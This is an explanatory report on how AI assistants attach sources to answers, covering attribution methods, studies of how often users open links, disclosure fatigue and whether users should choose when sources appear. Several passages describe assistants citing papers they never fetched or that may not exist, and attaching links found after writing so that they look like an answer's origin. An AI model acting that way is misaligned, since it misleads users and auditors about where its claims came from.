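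Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on one of their models to see whether it could tell which claims were made from memory and which were based on the passages. It scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This task is harder than the one ContextCite was designed for, since a passage can raise the probability of a claim without being its source.

The best method they tried compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. But most of the claims it flagged had actually come from the passages, because the method detects what a model has learned rather than what it used. One model could produce 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

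Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful, so they examine the model's internal components instead. According to Abbas and colleagues, they found that in one 8-billion-parameter model, the process that produced citations relied on shallow cues and ran in parallel with the one that produced the answer. Outsiders cannot examine most commercial models this way, and for many they cannot even get the probabilities that ContextCite needs.

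### Tracing an answer to training data

Training documents are harder to test because they are no longer present when the model answers. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, offers a tool that finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in that data. According to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), the tool keeps the longer and more unusual stretches and shows up to ten documents for each. For one model, it searches 3.2 billion documents. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the institute has sorted the text in advance, like the entries in a dictionary.

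When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found training documents containing those words, and the user could open one and follow its address to the original web page. A match like this proves that the wording was in the training data, which is useful in an argument about copying, but it doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and the document may be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

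The lack of a match proves even less, because a model can reproduce the substance of a document in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this with computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables in longer passages, the exact matches broke into short fragments that many programs share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. The tool also requires access to the complete training data, which companies often keep secret.

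Other methods try to estimate causes. Influence functions approximate how the model would change if the developer retrained it without a given document. A document scores high if training on it moves the model's parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether these scores find the right documents. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, confirmed that the model had learned it from those sentences, and then looked at which sentences scored highest. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. They also describe earlier work on larger models, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

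Which sources get credit also depends heavily on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between those that rely on different kinds of information, such as shared wording and the effects of training. If a company paid authors according to the scores these methods produce, an author might earn a good sum under one method and almost nothing under another. A legal test of whether a source made a "significant contribution", like one that a UK regulator has dropped, would have the same problem.

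A developer could instead build source tracking into training. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each training document and taught a model to give the right identifier with its answer. This worked reasonably well on invented biographies in which every fact appeared in only one document. On the web, thousands of pages repeat the same warning about aspirin, so it is unclear which identifier would be right.

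### What a rule could demand

Regulators could require supporting sources now. For example, they could require factual claims about health, law or money to link to a passage that supports them, set minimum levels of precision and recall, and have people grade a sample of answers. The rule would have to define what counts as a claim and require links to the actual page. Companies would dispute some of the grades, but an outside auditor could grade the answers without access to the model.

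A rule could reasonably require less for contributing sources. A company can record which pages its software gave to the model, and whether the software fetched them before or after the model wrote the answer. If someone disputes an answer, the company can run the model again without some of those pages and report how much the answer changes. For training data, the company can at most report matching documents and estimates of their influence, and outsiders cannot check either without access to the data.

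A rule that demanded the true origin of every claim would therefore encourage companies to present guesses as facts. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation, but nobody can yet reliably detect when a model is doing this. A more practical rule would require the assistant to say how the link was added. If the software found the Mayo Clinic page only after the model had written the ulcer claim, the assistant could label the page as support found afterwards. The aspirin user could still check the claim, and an investigator would know not to treat the page as the claim's origin.

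## What do people do with the sources they are shown?

A link helps a reader check an answer only if the reader looks at it, however carefully the assistant labels it. Most users say in surveys that they check AI answers at least sometimes. But when researchers record behaviour, they find that people open few of the links, and that a link can raise trust in an answer even if the reader never opens it.

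### What people say about checking

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

People most often checked by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what others had written about the topic. Asked for their reasons, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, and 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing them on. About 40% were testing the chatbot's accuracy, and 38.9% checked because the subject was important.

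Other answers suggest that people check inconsistently. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average agreement was 3.41 with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 with a statement that they didn't check unless something looked obviously false. One interviewee said they would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush, because it meant extra work.

People also say they check more when an answer matters. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, mostly open-ended questions. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would do no harm, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be right. About 11% described adjusting their trust like this, though others may do so without mentioning it. This works only if people recognise which questions are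 important. Someone with a sore back may consider a lunchtime painkiller too minor to think about the risk of a heart attack.

Ryser and colleagues cite two surveys with much gloomier results. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users verified it regularly. These figures are compatible with the 94.7%, since a person who checks one answer in twenty verifies sometimes but not regularly.

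### What people do

The best-known figure on clicks comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI Overview. They clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

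Pew could not see the exact pages people saw, so it repeated their searches in April and collected up to three links from each Overview. It would have missed a click on a fourth link. It also credited the Overview with clicks on links that appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, which could have inflated the count. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 1%, but it is unlikely to be large.

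The comparison between 8% and 15% is less reliable because Google shows Overviews mostly for longer searches and questions, and people might click less after such searches anyway. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with an experiment. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension. For one group, chosen at random, the extension hid every Overview and moved the other results up. Another group used Google as usual, and the extension sent a smaller third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

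When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results on average, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61, so the Overviews cut these clicks by about 38%. The researchers later revised the estimate to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, and reported that searches ending without a click rose by 34.5%. People whose Overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches as people who saw them. The sample consisted of active desktop users, so behaviour on phones could differ.

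So people rarely click the links in an AI summary, and the summary also leads them to open fewer pages overall. This matters for checking because people often learn things they weren't looking for when they read a page. Without a summary, the aspirin user might have opened the FDA paper to find out about timing and come across the warning about coated tablets.

Evidence on chatbots is thinner. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The instructions didn't mention references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction with most systems was still above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are far too few to show which system's design works best, since one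 or two who checked often could change the ranking. But the students rarely clicked, even though being asked to judge accuracy should have encouraged them to check.

A larger experiment shows how much individuals differ. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Four of the answers came with three links each. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, 45 opened at least one for each of those four answers, and 74 did so for only some of them.

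| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | People who say they sometimes check | 94.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | People who opened at least one link during the experiment | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers with links where the person opened at least one | 26% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems | About 12% |
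| Pew Research Center | Visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a click on one of its links | 1% |

Part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from counting different things. If 100 people each ask a chatbot 20 questions in a week and check one answer each, all 100 can truthfully say that they sometimes check, but only 5% of the answers were checked. Many people also check by running a new search or asking a friend, which a count of clicks on the assistant's links misses. Some people probably exaggerate as well, but none of these studies compared the same people's survey answers with their everyday clicks, so nobody can say how much of the gap is exaggeration.

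### How links affect people who don't open them

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how links affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read nine answers that Google's AI had written about topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with links, and a comparison group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

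The links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. These effects are small, since 0.091 points is about 1.5% of the scale's range. They are unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence looked weaker in a more cautious test that repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups (p = 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing).

In three of the nine answers that each person in the link group saw, the researchers also replaced one link with a broken one or with a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and willingness to share them barely changed. Participants spent longer on the first answer than on later ones, but a bad link did not detectably lower their trust even in that answer.

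Li and Aral reasonably conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid. But the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all invalid, because each answer with invalid links also had working ones. The margin of error also allows for invalid links reducing trust by about 0.05 points, which would cancel roughly half the benefit of having links.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes a harsher test, in which participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and saw the answer with no links, one link or five. Some got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. Others got links the researchers had picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so a question about cooking might come with a link about football. Ryser and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments on trust in AI answers, report that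 people tend to trust text with references even when the references are irrelevant or invented. Trust typically falls when people check the references and find them wrong.

One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", which might explain why a link can persuade readers who don't open it. It is sensible to assume that a person who gives a source has done research, because naming a false one risks embarrassment, but the assumption is less sensible for software that attaches links automatically, sometimes after the model has written the answer.

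Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 chatbot users a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Below the answer was either nothing, a confidence rating in one of several forms, or icons for the sources. One version combined the icons with an answer worded to express high or low confidence. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated it again.

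Before people knew whether the answer was right, the indicators made small differences to their trust. Source icons, for example, produced 0.157 standard deviations more trust than a confidence percentage. Once people knew, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the indicators on trust, while correctness had a very large effect of 1.935 standard deviations.

The effect vanished because an indicator is only a clue to whether an answer is right, and people don't need the clue once they know. Outside an experiment, nobody tells them whether the answer is right, so this result doesn't make sources pointless. The ratings people gave before learning the truth are more worrying. They scored correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and wrong answers 3.63, so they could hardly tell the difference, with or without indicators. But they saw only a still image and could not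 open the sources, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing sources, not of using them.

### Do sources reduce over-reliance?

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources help people avoid over-reliance, defined here as accepting Theta's wrong answers. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with links, and whether it came with an explanation. Every participant saw all eight combinations, randomly assigned to the eight questions.

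| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the assistant gave a bare answer, links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But assistants rarely give bare answers. When the answer also had an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points, and more than three-quarters of people still accepted the wrong answers. Links also made people more confident in their own final answers. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, that confidence averaged 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them.

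When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no links. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. They chose to click, however, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

The links in the experiment mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, which often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. The benefit would probably be smaller with the weaker links that auditors have found in real products. The questions made the test harder, however, because the researchers had deliberately chosen ones that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A wrong answer to such a question sounds plausible, so people had little reason to be suspicious.

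In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because the linked pages contradicted it, and 29 said they had rejected one because it had no sources. A missing link can therefore serve as a warning, which would be useful when a model answers from memory. Readers lose that warning if the software always attaches a link.

### How the layout changes what people look at

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Participants researched the question with an AI assistant that showed its sources in one of four ways:

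- The collapsed list stayed hidden until the reader pressed a button.
- The pop-up card appeared when the reader pointed at a citation.
- The footer listed all the sources at the end of each answer.
- The sidebar showed each source next to the sentence that cited it.

Participants moved the mouse over source cards an average of 33 times with the sidebar and 26 times with the footer, but only about six times with the pop-up cards and five with the collapsed list. Some of this difference arises because a mouse will cross a card that is always on the screen. In all four layouts, people opened fewer than one source per answer. They opened the most with the collapsed list, about 4.5 per session, and the fewest with the pop-up cards, about 1.2.

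Participants put about 5.4 citations in their essays whichever layout they used. With the pop-up cards, they cited sources more than four times as often as they opened one. They had usually seen a title, the name of the site and a short excerpt, and apparently found that enough.

The layout had no detectable effect on trust, but it affected the quality of the essays, which the researchers used a language model to score for critical thinking. People with the sidebar wrote somewhat worse essays than people with the collapsed list when the assistant cited few sources, but the researchers estimated that they wrote better ones once it gave more than roughly 20 citations per session. A typical participant saw about 26.

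Everyone in this experiment had to cite at least four sources and had watched a video on how the layout worked. The aspirin user, who has no essay to write, would probably give the sidebar much less attention. The finding most likely to carry over is that people will look at a source when doing so takes almost no effort. Some of the people Warren's team interviewed likewise preferred to see the relevant passage itself and not only a link.

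### If so few people click, why require sources?

An opponent of mandatory sources could use these numbers to argue that the requirement is wasteful. If readers open the links on 1% of visits, a law that requires links burdens every answer to help very few people. Everyone else sees an answer that may look better researched than it is. Three replies are possible, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

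One argument for showing links is that they are worthwhile even if only a few people check them. Kim and colleagues provide good evidence that sources can help the people who see them. Because they assigned the links at random, they could show that the links reduced agreement with wrong answers, even though people opened one for only about a quarter of the answers. If a million people saw the advice about ibuprofen and only 1% opened the FDA paper, 10,000 people would still have a chance to notice the warning about coated tablets.

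It is less clear that these 10,000 people would protect the other 990,000. About half the people Warren and colleagues surveyed said they check facts before passing them on, which could stop some errors from spreading. But in Li and Aral's experiment, links also made people more willing to share an answer, and a bad link didn't noticeably reduce that willingness. Neither study followed what happened after someone found a mistake.

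Another reply is that outside auditors can use the links on everyone's behalf. Researchers already do this. Ouyang and Narechania graded 1,517 references from the nine systems for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and authority. ChatGPT's references scored 15.48 out of 20 on average, while those of Hunyuan-TurboS, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 11.65. The students in the same study showed little sign of noticing such differences, and were generally satisfied even with systems whose references were poor. The grades involve judgement, and the models date from July 2025.

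Li and Aral similarly found errors in two of the nine answers they collected from Google for their experiment when they followed the links. One of them, about fighting inflation, recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened that link could have spotted the mistake quickly.

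Auditors need access to the sources, but they don't need a link after every sentence on every user's screen. A provider could give them the same information in a downloadable file. Audits are therefore a better reason to require providers to disclose sources than to require them to display sources prominently.

The remaining argument for showing sources is that providers will take more care if anyone might catch their mistakes. People do seem to lose trust in a chatbot when they learn it was wrong. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust among participants who had seen a confidence indicator fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale when they learned of the error, and by more if the chatbot had signalled high confidence. The reaction may be milder in everyday use, since 49% of the users in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said that AI errors had not changed their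 trust.

But in that experiment the researchers exposed every error themselves. Providers normally face much weaker pressure, because readers rarely open a link and don't seem to punish a bad one. Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that marked which statements Google could or could not confirm, and it lowered trust by 0.157 points. A provider that cared only about trust scores would add links, do little to check them, and avoid telling readers where the answer was doubtful. None of these studies tracked whether a provider improved its sources after someone exposed a fault. For now, any pressure on providers to improve their sources probably depends on auditors, journalists or regulators who open the links and publish what they find.

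## When does showing more sources do harm?

Links seem to help some readers judge an answer, but attaching them to everything may make them less useful, because people tend to pay less attention to each notice as they see more of them. This decline, called disclosure fatigue, can happen because people have seen the same notice many times before (habituation) or because they face more notices at once than they have time to consider (overload).

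Unread notices can still protect the company that shows them, because they shift the blame to the reader. If the aspirin user had a heart attack, the company could reply that the warning about coated tablets was one click away.

### What hospitals have measured

People often dismiss cookie banners and security warnings without reading them. Hospitals have more detailed records of how people respond to notices, because their software logs each alert and what the clinician did about it. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, the software can show an alert, which the doctor accepts or overrides. Doctors override most of these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

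That figure exaggerates the problem, because a doctor can override an alert and still act on it. The Medina doctors' two most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers then sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

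Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of overload from those of habituation. They studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

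These results point to overload. Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders from the month they appeared, and found no steady decline in acceptance. But six reminders are not many, and the paper cites another study in which the response rate to an alert about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If the overload pattern carries over to AI assistants, a long answer that repeats the same FDA link after each of six sentences would be worse than a short answer with one link, even for someone who has used assistants for years.

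### The argument against mandatory disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed research on laws that make one party inform another, covering loan terms, medical consent forms, contracts and many other cases. They concluded that such laws usually fail. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

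Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure succeeds only if a long series of unlikely steps all happen. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it honestly, and readers must find, understand, remember and use it. Hospital privacy notices fail early in this series. In one study they cite, the typical notice ran to six pages, and about 80% of people living near the hospital would have had difficulty understanding it.

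Even clear notices would run into what the professors call the accumulation problem. They imagine Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets, from the warning on the toaster cord to a 2,023-word pharmacy privacy notice. In the evening he falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house, the one decision that really needed his attention. A notice can therefore do well when researchers test it alone but fail in ordinary life, where people meet many others.

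Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe how disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term, often partly because the company hid it. A company that handed over the required form can argue that it hid nothing, even if nobody could have understood it. Disclosure also tends to help educated people most. A pharmacist with a sore back would find the warning about coated tablets in the FDA paper within a minute, while many others would give up on the first page.

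In *TMI?*, a review of the professors' later book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of this criticism but rejects their conclusion that lawmakers should presume against disclosure. One study found that food-borne illness fell by 20% when Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Similar grades in San Diego and New York brought no health benefit, but nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its score in later inspections. Bubb responds by asking what Los Angeles did better.

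Bubb's salad dressing example bears more directly on who should decide. Before a 1990 US law required nutrition labels, manufacturers usually put them on low-fat dressings and left them off high-fat ones. After labels became mandatory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, which suggests that shoppers had not treated a missing label as a bad sign. AI providers free to choose when to show sources would have a similar incentive to show them for well-supported answers and omit them for weak ones.

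In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts adds that a duty to report can make a firm examine its own conduct, whatever the public does with the report. He also objects that the book confuses government mandates with fine print such as Apple's iTunes terms, much of which companies write to protect themselves.

The book's critics make a stronger case than the book does about simple ratings and information that specialists use. A link to a source is harder to defend on those grounds, because it gives the reader more to read, whereas a restaurant grade gives the result of an inspection someone else has done.

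### Do links tire readers out?

The comparison with hospitals may overstate the problem, because a doctor has to deal with an alert before continuing, while a reader can skip a small link in the text. A doctor who dismisses an alert has also rejected a specific warning, but a reader may ignore a link because they have no doubts to settle.

He and Liu's experiment offers the most direct evidence. With pop-up cards, participants found the task more demanding as citations increased. With the footer, they added far fewer citations to their essays after the fourth exchange, although they spent about as long writing. The researchers suspect that people didn't want to scroll back to sources under earlier answers. However, 61% of participants stopped after the fourth exchange, the last compulsory one, so the later figures come from a smaller group.

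He and Liu didn't assign the number of citations either. It depended partly on what people asked, and questions that produced many citations may have been harder to write about. The typical session lasted 23 minutes, long enough to observe overload but not habituation. None of the studies of AI citations described so far followed the same readers over weeks or months, so they can't show whether people check less as links become familiar.

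### What people infer from a missing label

Marking some items can also change what people think of unmarked ones. In the implied truth effect, readers who see fact-checkers' warnings on some false stories assume that stories without one have passed a check. The effect was first measured for headlines. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by about 3.2% of the scale and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 1.1%.

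Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI-origin labels. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with images that AI had made or altered. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images, and raised it by 0.057 for unlabelled ones. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, so some of the extra trust was deserved. The study was too small to establish that the increase differed between the two kinds of image. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

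A label about how an image was made can also affect whether people believe the text beside it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They apparently took the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true.

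Labels on text may have less effect. In an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the people who saw a policy message labeled as written by AI or by a human believed the label. The labels had no significant effect on how much the message persuaded them, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it.

None of these experiments tested citations. With citations, the implied truth effect might work in reverse, because users can take a missing link as a warning. They might then doubt the ulcer claim even though it is true. A note that a claim came from the model's memory is closer to a fact-checker's warning. If the assistant put such a note on the ulcer claim and nothing on the lunch claim, the user might assume that someone had checked the lunch claim.

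### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how a link could do more harm than good:

Net value per claim = *p*·*c*·*d*·*L* − *c*·*t* − *k* − *p*·(1 − *c*)·*r*·*L*

- *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the reader checks the link.
- *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error.
- *L* is the loss if the reader acts on the error.
- *t* is the cost of checking, mainly time.
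- *k* is the cost of the clutter that the link adds.
- *r* is the chance that the link's mere presence makes a reader who doesn't check act on the error.

Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong, 10% of readers check, and checking reveals 60% of errors. Let the loss be 100 points, the effort of checking 0.5 and the clutter 0.02. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 0.3 points. Checking subtracts 0.05 on average, and clutter subtracts another 0.02. If *r* is 5%, false reassurance subtracts 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.225, and the net value is 0.005. If *r* is 8%, false reassurance subtracts 0.36, and the net value is −0.13.

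One might expect a link to become more valuable as the stakes rise, but this depends on *r*:

| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 5% | 0.005 | 0.68 |
| *r* = 8% | −0.13 | −0.67 |

When a claim is wrong, the link saves *c*·*d* of its readers, or 6%, from believing it. If *r* is 8%, the link also misleads (1 − *c*)·*r* of them, or 7.2%. Because it misleads more readers than it saves, the harm grows with the loss from believing a wrong claim. Fatigue can also make the link harmful, because tired readers check less. With *r* at 5%, the net value falls from 0.005 to −0.13 when the share of readers who check drops from 10% to 5%.

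These numbers are not a reliable estimate for real assistants, mainly because the value of *r* is so uncertain. Li and Aral found that links slightly raised trust even when some were invalid, which suggests that *r* is above zero. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had links but didn't open them rejected wrong answers somewhat more often than people who had no links. The formula also leaves out readers who accept a correct answer because of a link, and the value that auditors and authors get from links.

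### Showing fewer sources, or showing them better

Layered display puts a short answer on the screen and keeps the sources behind a button or marker. This reduces clutter but could also make people less likely to check the sources. He and Liu's results are fairly encouraging, since participants with the collapsed list spent the most time reading sources, about 69 seconds on average, compared with 52 for the sidebar and 23 for the pop-up cards. But someone who only wants to know about lunch may never press the button. Anything that could reverse the advice, such as the warning about coated tablets, should appear in the answer itself.

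A provider could also show sources only for claims above a certain level of risk. In the calculation, with *r* at 5%, a link is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about 93 points. With *r* at 8%, a link isn't worthwhile however large the possible loss, and the provider would have to improve the links or get more people to check them before adding any.

Hospitals have tried something similar by ranking alerts by severity. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have found this feasible. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre adopted stricter criteria that cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff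 became more willing to accept the remaining ones.

A risk threshold works only if someone recognises the risk in advance, so it would be safer to require sources by subject, for example for all advice about medicines, than to judge each question separately. Marking the doubtful parts of an answer can do harm. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

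Readers can check a claim faster when the system quotes the relevant passage instead of only linking to it. Warren and colleagues also cite fact-checking research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could open it within the page, for example with a dropdown button. Suppose a quotation raises the share of readers who check from 10% to 30%, reduces the effort of checking to 0.1 and increases clutter to 0.05. Even with *r* at 8%, the net value for a loss of 100 points rises from −0.13 to 0.54.

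The benefit depends on what the assistant quotes. If the passage leaves out the detail that would expose the error, so that checking reveals only 20% of errors instead of 60%, the net value falls to −0.06. The FDA's sentence about waiting 30 minutes would support the timing claim but wrongly reassure someone with coated tablets. That user needs the sentence about coated aspirin, which software that searches for text agreeing with the answer is unlikely to pick.

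## Should the user decide?

Since a link can help one reader and get in another's way, a provider could leave the choice to the person asking. Assistants already do this to some extent. But users who ask for sources can get quite different things, depending on whether the assistant looked for them before or after writing the answer.

### What users can control now

Users can switch on a search or research mode before they ask. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some version of this, and a research mode may read dozens of pages over several minutes before it returns a report with citations. The assistant fetches sources after the user makes this choice but before it writes, so they can shape the answer. It might, for example, find the FDA's warning about coated tablets in time to use it. Users still don't have full control, because an administrator may have switched search off.

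A user can also save a standing instruction for every conversation, such as "always give your sources". If the instruction prompts the model to search, the result is much like search mode. If the model answers from memory, it may cite a paper without fetching it, and that paper may not contain the claim or even exist. Instructions also tend to be weaker than switches, as the Icelandic service's list of trusted sites showed.

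The simplest option is for the user to read the answer and then ask, "What is your source?" For the timing claim, the assistant fetched the FDA paper before it wrote, so it can point to that paper. For the ulcer claim, which the model recalled from training, it can only search now and cite the Mayo Clinic page it finds. Both replies would look the same to the user. Asking the model whether it read the page before answering may not help, because it could get that wrong. The software's record of what the assistant fetched, and when, is better evidence.

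Opening a hidden panel differs from the other options because the assistant has already attached the sources. Ouyang and Narechania catalogued how nine assistants displayed references in July 2025. All nine put references in the text, six also had a sidebar, and five had a list below the answer. Six used buttons, and seven showed a preview when the reader pointed at a reference. Even when users decide whether to look, the provider largely decides what they can see. Claude gave ten references every time, however complicated the question, which the researchers attribute to a fixed setting. DeepSeek gave 2.1 on average, and its number changed the most when they repeated a question.

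### The case for user choice

People use assistants for different purposes. A pharmacist who asks about aspirin and ibuprofen may want the FDA paper more than the answer, but someone who has the answer read aloud while cooking does not want to hear web addresses. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that no single layout is best, and suggest that assistants could adapt, for example by giving students references in the text and giving experts concise answers. But many experts would want the references more than anyone, so designers can easily guess wrong, and letting users choose avoids the need to guess.

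Sources also take up users' time, and users know things that the assistant doesn't, such as how much depends on the answer and whether they have already asked a doctor. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that knowing the chatbot's confidence would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". People make such judgements all the time, often sensibly. Someone settling a bet about a film does not need footnotes, and a rule requiring them on every answer would mostly waste that person's attention.

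### People who don't ask

Users ask for a source only if they suspect they might need one, and a plausible error gives them no reason to. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones. Confident wording can make this worse. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A user who thinks this way would ask for sources when an answer sounded unsure, but not when it was confidently worded and wrong.

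The people who benefited from opening links in Kim and colleagues' experiment may also have been the more careful ones. If so, letting users decide gives the most help to the people who need it least. This objection is a reasonable inference, but neither experiment measured whether the people who are easiest to mislead are also the least likely to ask for sources.

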